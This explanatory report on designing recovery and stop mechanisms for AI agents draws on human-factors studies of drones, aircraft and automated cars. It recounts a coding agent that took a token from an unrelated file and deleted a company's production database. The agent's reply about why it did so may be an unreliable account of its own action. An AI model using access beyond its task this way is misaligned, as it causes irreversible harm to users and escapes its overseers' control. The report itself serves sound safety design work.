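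## Third view: actions are delayed or can be undone

The first two views depend on a person or software recognising a wrong action before it does harm. Supporters of the third view expect people to react late, so they want designers to allow more time to stop or undo an action. A designer can do little to help users understand a shell command faster, but can keep a deleted database recoverable for two days.

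This approach covers some mistakes that approval and screening both miss. For example, the user requested the deployment command and auto mode cleared it, but it also overwrote a source file. If the system had kept a copy, the user could have restored the file with little trouble. Recovery also works when the model has forgotten its instructions or the user has clicked "approve" without reading.

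### Veto windows, soft deletes and staged changes

Besides the veto window, designers can use a soft delete or staged changes. A soft delete takes effect immediately, but the system keeps the data for a while so that a person can restore it. With staged changes, the system collects the agent's edits in a list and applies them only when a person commits them. The table shows what each design would do if an agent mistakenly tried to delete ten files.

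| | Veto window (30 seconds) | Soft delete (30 days) | Staged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the request | Files still in place | Files missing from the folder | Files still in place |
| What could alert the user | A notice | A notice, or the missing files | The list of ten deletions |
| If the user does nothing | Files erased after 30 seconds | Files erased after 30 days | Files stay |
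| Cost when the agent was right | A short delay | Storage space | Somebody has to review and commit |

The veto window is the weakest of these because nothing changes until it closes, so the user can learn that something is wrong only from a notice. After a soft delete, the loss itself can prompt someone to ask questions while the data still exists, for example when a colleague can't open a document or a website goes down.

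Staged changes are a form of approval, because nothing takes effect if the user does not respond. Unlike with ordinary approval prompts, the agent can keep working, and the user sees the combined result once. Staging protects the user only if the agent cannot commit the changes itself.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers relied on. The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day.

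The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in staging, a test copy of the system. When a credential did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage behind a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token, which works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and by Crane's account, the production database and the backups stored with it were gone in nine seconds.

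When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may be unreliable, but the mistake is plausible, and a person approving the command might have made it too. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it was the live database.

A stop key would have been little use, because a single request did all the damage and it ran on Railway's servers. But Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes, so a 48-hour recovery window would have left him more than 47 hours to spare.

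### The window that the agent bypassed

Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only those made through its dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. A deletion made there first appeared in a list of staged changes. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, only an administrator could commit a destructive change, and they had to pass a second login check if the customer had set one up. Railway then started the 48-hour delay and emailed the administrators.

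The agent sent its request through Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that automated scripts rely on the API to carry out any request with a valid token, and that Railway treated the agent's request like any other.

At least one customer had already run into the same gap. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help on Railway's support forum after deleting the wrong volume, which held production data, through the API. An employee replied that the API deletes permanently, as its documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee offered no way to recover the data, and the forum software later marked the question as solved because nobody had posted for a while. The post does not mention an agent, so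 the gap probably puts people's data at risk too. Agents increase the risk because they tend to use the API where a person would use the dashboard.

PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, people arrived at its customers' offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

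The company eventually recovered its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days.

Crane had believed that the backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. This made little difference to the car-rental firms that weekend. With an undo, customers know in advance that they can get the data back, and they can restore it themselves. PocketOS had to depend on Railway's engineers, and for more than a day nobody could promise that the recovery would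 work.

Railway then changed the API so that deletions through it have the same two-day grace period as those in the dashboard. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another customer, sungkhum, asked about the incident, and an employee confirmed the change. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

Crane had asked for more, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also wanted tokens limited to particular operations and backups stored away from the original data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens already existed, though the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A confirmation step would have kept PocketOS online, because the deletion would never have run. With the 48-hour delay alone, the company would still have had an outage until somebody clicked "restore".

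Abdelwahab's conclusion that the problem can't happen again is true only if every route to the data has the delay. A company can easily forget a route, as Railway did when it protected the one that people use but not another.

### How a delayed deletion works

Abdelwahab's earlier article prints simplified code for the delay, which predates the incident:

1. The system marks the volume with a deletion date 48 hours ahead.
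2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a signal from outside or for the time to run out.
4. If the signal is a cancellation, it clears the date and restores the volume.
5. Otherwise, it erases the data from the disk and removes the records.

If something goes wrong during the wait, the system clears the deletion date and reports the error. This is sensible because it leaves the customer with an extra volume rather than a missing one.

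The system delays deleting a volume only if the request asks for a delay and includes certain details, such as which user made it. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately, so a missing detail can make the deletion permanent. An interface for agents would be safer if it delayed deletion by default and required a special request to delete at once.

Step 3 also allows the wait to be cut short, because any signal other than a cancellation ends it and starts the permanent deletion. Customers may need this, for example to remove a leaked file full of personal data, which a soft delete would otherwise keep for two more days. But an agent that can send this signal can bypass the protection, just like an agent that can empty the trash folder. The agent's token should let it request a deletion but not shorten the wait.

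The email in step 2 is useful only if somebody reads it. An agent that tidies its user's inbox, as Summer Yue's did, could archive the warning about its own mistake.

The user also has to know how to restore the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes deleting a development database by mistake while it was still in use. The customer found the volume, saw from the listing that Railway would not erase it until 23 July, and attached it to a service. The listing then showed the volume as "Ready", but it was still soft-deleted and the customer could not open it. The database held only test data, but with a production database, time spent working out the right command would have used up part of the 48 hours available for restoring it.

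How long a window should be depends on how long a loss is likely to go unnoticed. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers were calling on Saturday morning, but staff at an office that closes for the weekend would have discovered the loss on Monday, too late to undo it. People also notice the loss of a live database quickly because it stops the business. If an agent deletes an archive that somebody opens once a quarter, even 30 days may be too short.

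### Do people use a veto window?

During a veto window, the action hasn't happened yet, so its effects can't alert people that something is wrong. The window's value therefore depends on whether people respond to the notice. Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from simulations in which one person supervises several drones.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent (approval) with management by exception (veto). McCarley and Wickens summarise the experiment in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones and had to find four targets, three enemy and one friendly, while avoiding enemy fire. Some had no automated help, and the others had automation that was reliable either 100 or 95 percent of the time.

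The researchers measured mission efficiency as

enemy targets destroyed ÷ missiles fired.

Efficiency was highest with consent, and about the same with exception as with no automation. Participants were also more likely to catch the less reliable system's false alarms under consent. They rated their awareness of the situation as especially low when they had only a veto over the less reliable system. But when the automation was imperfect, consent was more demanding than exception by one of the two workload measures.

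Ruff and four colleagues (2004) did not reproduce this advantage in follow-up work. They gave participants 40 seconds to override the system's handling of an image and 15 seconds to override a change of route, and found no consistent difference between consent and exception. Participants often carried out the system's recommendation themselves before the time ran out, in effect treating the veto window as an approval prompt. They did this more often with two drones than with four.

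The researchers suspected that the windows were too long to show a difference, so they ran a second experiment with four drones and windows as short as 15 seconds for images and 10 seconds for routes. With these shorter windows, participants who had only a veto reported a higher workload and did worse on both tasks, and the system acted on its own more often.

These results suggest that it is hard to choose a good length for a veto window in a busy interface. If the window is long, attentive users respond as they would to an approval prompt, and the main difference is that the action still runs when nobody is there. If it is short, people feel rushed and perform worse. The drone study in *Teammates Instead of Tools* had results more favourable to vetoes.

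Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto over simulated weapons. Twelve people each supervised four drones attacking a list of targets, with three people assigned to each of four interfaces. With three of the interfaces, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. With the fourth, the system did both, and participants could veto the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Occasionally, a message in a chat window removed a target from the list. A participant who missed or forgot the message could destroy a target that was off limits.

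This happened seven times in the busy sessions and once in the quiet ones. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the fuller report on the experiment, found that the veto interface performed best on several measures but led to more strikes on friendly targets.

That finding needs caution because the number of wrongly destroyed targets did not differ significantly between interfaces, and eight errors among 12 people are too few to establish much. People using the most basic interface, who fired every weapon by hand, also made more of these errors than those using the two intermediate ones, so missing a chat message is not a problem only with veto windows.

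Still, some of the people with the veto let the wrong weapons be released, even though this group scored highest on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to complacency, and they doubt that a veto is suitable where a wrong action could do great harm. The set-up resembles an agent's work in that the information that made the action wrong was in another window. A notice that an agent will delete ten old drafts in 30 seconds may be clear, but to catch the mistake the user has to remember that one of them is now a signed contract.

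### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators of real weapons have faced similar decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was flying straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

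The crew decided to fire, so this case is closer to a mistaken approval than to a veto that ran out. Some accounts confusingly describe the battery as "autonomous", but FlightGlobal (2004) connects that term with the battery's communications equipment. It did not mean that the missiles launched themselves. The US investigation, as reported in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had fired under existing procedures and rules.

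Much had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The criteria in the Patriot computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The official inquiry thought that they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the aircraft's identification equipment. By the time the crew had to decide, they could not control most of these factors.

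The published summary of the inquiry, which *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* reproduces, states that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and engage early. The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is a good argument for delay, because waiting would have brought new information. But delay can also be dangerous, since a crew that waits when the missile is real may be killed.

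In the second case, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, later argued that crews had come to trust the automation too readily and lacked the expertise to question it. If he is right, a longer window to intervene would have helped only crews with enough expertise to use it. Similarly, two minutes to veto a database command won't help a user who doesn't understand the command.

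### A day in public view

A one-day delay may not give people enough time to stop a harmful action. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, had such a delay and still lost roughly $180 million in an attack in April 2022. People with a stake in Beanstalk could vote on changes to the software that controlled its funds, and an emergency rule let a proposal with a two-thirds majority take effect after one day. The attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer the funds to the attacker. It was public for about a day, and nobody stopped it. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed enough cryptocurrency to win the vote alone, passed the proposal, emptied the funds and repaid the loan.

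Anyone could have read the proposal, but nobody was responsible for doing so. A reader would also have needed the skill to understand its code and the power to block it. The proposal had too few votes to pass until the final seconds, so even someone who had looked at it might have seen no urgency. A waiting period for an agent's actions therefore only delays harm unless a named person receives the notice, understands the action and has the authority to cancel it.

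### Actions that cannot be undone

A soft delete works because the system still has the data, but it cannot help when the harm comes from what other people have received. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, deleting the sender's copy leaves the recipient's copy in place. The speculative searches that Mohammadi and colleagues studied have the same problem. The only protection for such actions is to wait before sending, as email programs with an "undo send" button do by holding each message for a few seconds.

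Payments fall between the two. The sender can sometimes get the money back, but this may depend on a bank or the recipient. Other actions can be only partly undone. An agent can cancel a meeting it should not have called, but the guests get a second message and may already have changed their plans.

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEX, a system that builds undo into the software that runs agents, so that a person can judge an action after seeing its result. GoEX pairs an action with a reverse action if one exists. Otherwise, it limits the damage by restricting what the agent may do. It therefore requires advance knowledge of which actions are reversible, as does *AOSpec*, which relies on sandboxes.

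Undoing one step also becomes harder as later work builds on it. PocketOS took new bookings on its three-month-old backup while Railway was recovering the original database. Replacing the backup with the recovered original would have lost those bookings, so somebody presumably had to merge the two. An agent can create the same problem much faster. If it deletes a table at the start of a task and then makes 50 changes that assume the table is gone, restoring the table may break those changes. The person then has to choose between undoing everything, including the useful work, and repairing the system by hand.

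## Can a person react in time?

The three views first disagree about whether a person can react in time to stop a running agent. Supporters of the second view assume that people often can, and supporters of the third doubt it. There is little direct evidence on how fast people stop software agents, but researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking back control from automated cars, and investigators have examined two crashes of aircraft whose designers had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

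### How long drivers take to resume control

In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car steers and brakes by itself. Then the lane markings end or a crashed vehicle blocks the road, and the car usually alerts the driver with a takeover request. The researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Across 520 groups and conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The fastest group averaged 0.69 seconds and the slowest 19.79 seconds. In one of the fast studies, people just had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they used about a third of it.

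Individual response times vary even more than group averages. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive at a simulated 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and took longer if they had been busy with another task. Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

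This is good advice for agents too, because takeover times are skewed, with a minority of people taking much longer than average. Zhang and colleagues point out that these slow responses determine the risk of a collision. In some studies, some people never responded, and the averages leave them out.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which helps to isolate the effect of each one:

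| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Having more time before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies, but its result is plausible. A user working in another window can miss a new line in a terminal, just as a driver who is reading can miss a symbol on the dashboard.

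Drivers respond more slowly when a situation is less urgent. For a driver with a visual task and an audible alert, the statistical model of Zhang and colleagues predicts an average response time of 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation and 3.43 seconds in one with little urgency. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when the car gave three seconds' warning and 3.04 seconds when it gave seven. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so a slow response does not always show how fast a person can react.

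An agent's user, however, may not recognize the urgency. An obstacle in the road is clearly urgent, but a command that deletes the wrong folder looks much like one that deletes the right folder. The user may respond at the relaxed pace even though the files are disappearing.

### A first reaction and a correct one

Pressing a pedal shows that a driver has reacted, but not that the driver understands the situation. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured reaction and understanding separately in a simulator with 60 people. Some drove manually and some monitored the automation. Others read articles on a tablet or played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing.

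Kuehn and colleagues found that after a highly distracting automated drive, 90 percent of drivers looked at the road within three to four seconds and switched off the automation within seven to eight. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent to look at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers used as signs that drivers were aware of the traffic around them. Many drivers were therefore in control of the car for several seconds before they had checked whether it was safe to change lanes.

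Drivers who had only been monitoring the automation also reacted later than those who were driving manually. This is a problem for the second view because it suggests that even a person who watches the agent carefully will react more slowly than one who is doing the work.

Hurrying people can make their responses worse. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review evidence that drivers given short warnings take over quickly but poorly, and overreact. They propose measuring the "takeover buffer", the time available minus the time the driver needs, and recommend keeping it small but positive. If it is negative, the driver has to act before being ready. If the warning comes far too early, some drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

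### The four-second assumption on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It activated when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set it off shortly after take-off on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

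Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and respond within four seconds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed the same in its guidance. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* explains that the four seconds included one to recognise the emergency and three to react.

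Bellamy (2019) quotes the safety argument from an international review of the aircraft's certification. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. If the pilot took ten seconds to react, it would move 2.7 degrees.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take that long. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots, working with a colleague, reacted to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures expected to kill several people. Boeing's internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated both results and described four seconds as typical. The committee's staff found no record that Boeing had shared them with the FAA.

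The test showed that a typical response and a slow one could have very different outcomes, and Boeing designed for the typical one. It involved only two test pilots, so we can't infer from it how often a crew would be slow. The international review looked for studies to support the FAA's timing guidance and found none, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The simulator tests were also easier than the real emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. On the real flights, this fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous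 alerts could affect pilots' responses. On both accident flights and an earlier one that landed safely, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to counter it with the trim switches about three seconds after the movement stopped and 12 seconds after it began. During those 12 seconds, he had to pull on the control column to keep the aircraft climbing.

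The Lion Air crew's experience shows that a quick response may not be enough. The pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches, but it activated again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though not fully towards the end. A different pair of switches would have cut off the automatic commands altogether. An agent can similarly wear its user down if the user cancels one command and the agent tries another route to the same result. A stop control should therefore keep the agent stopped until the user restarts it.

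After the first crash, a Boeing official told a pilots' union that the trained pilot was "part of the system". Few pilots had known that MCAS existed. A developer who relies on users to press a stop key also makes them part of the safety system. The developer should therefore test how quickly users respond with the distractions and competing alerts they would have at work.

### How many files are lost before the agent stops

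A developer can do the same kind of multiplication for an agent. Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting 600 files, with these illustrative inputs:

- **Deletion rate:** two files per second, so the whole job takes five minutes.
- **Notification delay:** 15 seconds from the start of the deletions until the user's screen shows them.
- **Response time:** 12 seconds for the user to notice, understand and decide, borrowed from the low end of the time that distracted drivers needed to check the mirror and speedometer.
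- **Batch length:** 80 deletions, or 40 seconds, with each new batch starting as soon as the last one ends.

The user types a correction, which waits for the current batch to finish, as in the July version of OpenClaw. The user sends it at second 27 and the batch ends at second 40, so the stop latency is 13 seconds:

files lost = deletion rate × (notification delay + response time + stop latency) = 2 × (15 + 12 + 13) = 80.

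The table shows how many files each design change would save. The stop key in the table halts a batch within one second.

| Design | User acts at | Deletions stop at | Files lost | Files saved by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 s | 40 s | 80 | – |
| Immediate notification | 12 s | 40 s | 80 | 0 |
| One deletion every two seconds | 27 s | 160 s | 80 | 0 |
| Batches of 20 | 27 s | 30 s | 60 | 20 |
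| Stop key | 27 s | 28 s | 56 | 24 |
| Stop key and immediate notification | 12 s | 13 s | 26 | 54 |
| Stop key, immediate notification and one deletion every two seconds | 12 s | 13 s | 6 | 74 |
| Stop key, and a list of the files shown 15 seconds before the first deletion | 3 s before the start | Never start | 0 | 80 |

Neither immediate notification nor slower deletion saves anything if the user's message still has to wait for the whole batch to finish. Both changes become useful once the stop key can halt a batch, so developers should probably fix the stop first. Slowing the deletions also means that the job takes 20 minutes instead of five, even when the deletions are correct.

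A single response time hides much of the risk. With a stop key and immediate notification, the fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, at 1.9 seconds, would lose five files, and the slowest, at 25.7 seconds, would lose 53. In the original design, the slowest driver would send the correction at 40.7 seconds, just after the second batch had started, and lose 160 files. Sending it less than a second earlier would save 80 of them.

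### When the agent works for minutes or hours

Supporters of the second view can reply that these losses are small compared with the whole job. Even in the original design, the user saves 520 of the 600 files. Some agents work for much longer than five minutes, and Anthropic's longest Claude Code turns lasted more than 45 minutes. If the harmful step is visible early, a user who needs 25 seconds, or even several minutes, still has time to stop it.

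This is a good reply when the harm builds up gradually, as when an agent works through a folder or an inbox. It is much weaker when one action does all the damage, as at PocketOS. In that case, the length of the task matters only if the user can see the deletion coming.

Showing the step earlier may therefore help more than making the alert more striking. For cars, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend longer-range sensors, which give drivers enough time, over new kinds of takeover request that might save a fraction of a second. An agent could announce at the start that it intends to delete a database in half an hour, which would give the user far longer than any driver in these studies had.

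But an early announcement has to be accurate and specific. PocketOS's agent could not have given one, because it decided on the deletion partway through its task. A harness could still give a person time to react by holding the call when the agent makes it.

### What carries over from cars and cockpits

Reaction times from driving are only a rough guide to how quickly people would stop an agent, and they may be too short or too long.

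People supervising agents will probably respond more slowly than the drivers in these studies, partly because most of the drivers received a clear request to take over. In the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, the car detected every situation it could not handle and always gave a warning. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions usually does not detect the mistake, so it gives no warning. The 737 MAX is a closer comparison, because MCAS was acting on false information and the pilots had to work out what was wrong.

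The drivers were also in their seats and expecting to take over. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received requests 30 to 45 seconds apart. Someone who has left an agent running may be in a meeting or asleep, and could take hours to notice a notification, a delay that reacting quickly can't make up for. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover, but even a user at the same computer may have little practice at stopping an agent.

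An agent's user has less to do physically than a driver, who has to put down a tablet, take the wheel and find the pedals. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that changing posture can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. A person at a keyboard can press Escape almost at once. But if the command is unfamiliar, the user could easily spend more time understanding it than they save on movement.

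Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Drivers in a simulator may feel little danger and so respond less urgently than on the road. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Overall, these drivers were faster than the average in the pooled studies, but they were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the car. A programmer who starts an agent so they can do something else is more like the Tetris players.

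The most important difference is that a user can often pause an agent safely, whereas a driver can't stop in the middle of a motorway to think and a pilot has to keep flying. An agent that is deleting files can usually wait while its user reads the command, so the user can press stop on a suspicion and work out the details afterwards. Most of the time the user needs to understand the problem then no longer counts towards the timing condition. In the example with a stop key and immediate notification, a user who pressed the key after four seconds would lose ten files instead of 26.

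This works only if a mistaken stop does little harm. If pausing throws away an hour of work or leaves a database half changed, the user has good reason to make sure a stop is needed before pressing the key, which may take the full 12 seconds or more. A harness that can pause the agent and resume from the same point would help people react in time, even if it didn't help them judge the situation faster.

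## Will a person notice and understand?

A user who has a full minute to stop an agent from deleting files can still lose them, either because the user is looking at another window or because they see the deletions but mistake them for a routine clean-up. An approval prompt at least shows somebody the action, though it can't make them understand it. A stop button or a veto window helps only a person who notices the action.

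### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to measure the problem and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face in one small step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to press a key. Participants missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each of the next three. Researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

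*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a review by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), argues that keeping watch is tiring because it is demanding, not because it is boring. People who do it report high workload and stress, so asking someone to keep an eye on an agent demands more of them than it may seem.

Researchers dispute how far the finding applies outside the laboratory. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that experimenters partly create the decrement by giving people a dull task they did not choose and cannot leave. Researchers also disagree about what declines, since some people may become less willing to report a signal rather than less able to see it. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of both, along with lapses of attention.

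The clock test is a poor model of a typical Claude Code turn, which lasts less than a minute, but it is closer to the longest turns and to the work of someone who monitors agents for a whole shift. Feedback seems to help. In Mackworth's later trials, telling people whether they had caught each signal largely prevented the decline, and feedback may also have helped the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

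Rarity may matter more than duration. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that this effect largely disappeared in their version of the task if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses came from a habit of pressing "no". With harder images, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets despite being able to correct themselves. Letting users take back an approval for a short time would probably catch some hasty clicks, but not errors they never saw.

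People monitor automation less well when they have other work to do, and most users start an agent so that they can do something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer a cursor and manage fuel while an automated system monitored a set of engine gauges. Participants caught about 33 percent of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant, and 82 percent if its reliability alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

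A more reliable agent will therefore probably have a less alert supervisor, but the result can still be better overall. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful mistakes in a year and its user misses 30 percent of them. If a new version makes ten and the user misses 70 percent, the number that get through falls from 30 to seven. However, the user now catches only 30 percent of the mistakes, so the developer can no longer count on a person to catch most of them.

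### Watching instead of doing

A person watching the screen may still not understand what is happening. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system gave participants one of five levels of help: it did nothing, offered advice, acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or made every decision itself. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

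People who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They could still report what was on the display, but they were worse at explaining what it meant. People who had kept more control lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively following the system's answer.

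Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation took over more of the work, people performed better and had a lower workload while the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This suggests that an agent that lists old files for deletion is safer to supervise than one that picks the files and deletes them, even if both make the same mistakes.

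The trade-off may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no such trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. These operators have years of training and written procedures for when they lose their automation, so the result is encouraging for companies that can train their staff to supervise agents. It is weaker evidence about people without such training, such as someone who has just installed an agent to tidy an inbox.

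### Automation that changes what it is doing without telling anyone

Sarter and Woods studied a related problem in airliners. An autopilot has many modes and can switch between them without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft nears a target altitude. The only sign may be a few letters changing on a small panel. A pilot who misses the change expects the wrong behavior from the aircraft. Sarter and Woods call the result an "automation surprise".

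In *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000), Sarter and Woods reported how experienced pilots of the Airbus A320, a highly automated aircraft for its time, handled a full simulated flight. Mode errors still occurred, but there were more chances for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation acted by itself. Sarter and Woods suspected this was because the automation was more independent and its parts were more tightly linked.

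Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) later tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the panel that showed the automation's modes. They often failed to notice automatic mode changes, or to check that a mode they had selected was active, even though the panel showed this information the whole time.

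Agents have modes too. Claude Code behaves very differently in manual and auto mode, and a user who once clicked "don't ask again" may have forgotten doing so. When a command exceeds its time limit, Sema Code automatically moves it to the background. A user who does not notice may press stop, see the agent halt, and assume the command has halted too.

The comparison has limits because an airliner has a fixed set of modes that pilots learn in training, while an agent can write a new program for each task. But the agent also explains itself in ordinary language, which no autopilot of the 1990s did. This can help the user follow its plan if the explanation is accurate and the user reads it.

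### The Uber test car in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, combined most of these problems. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

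| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around the object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
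| About 1 | Still suppressing its response | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

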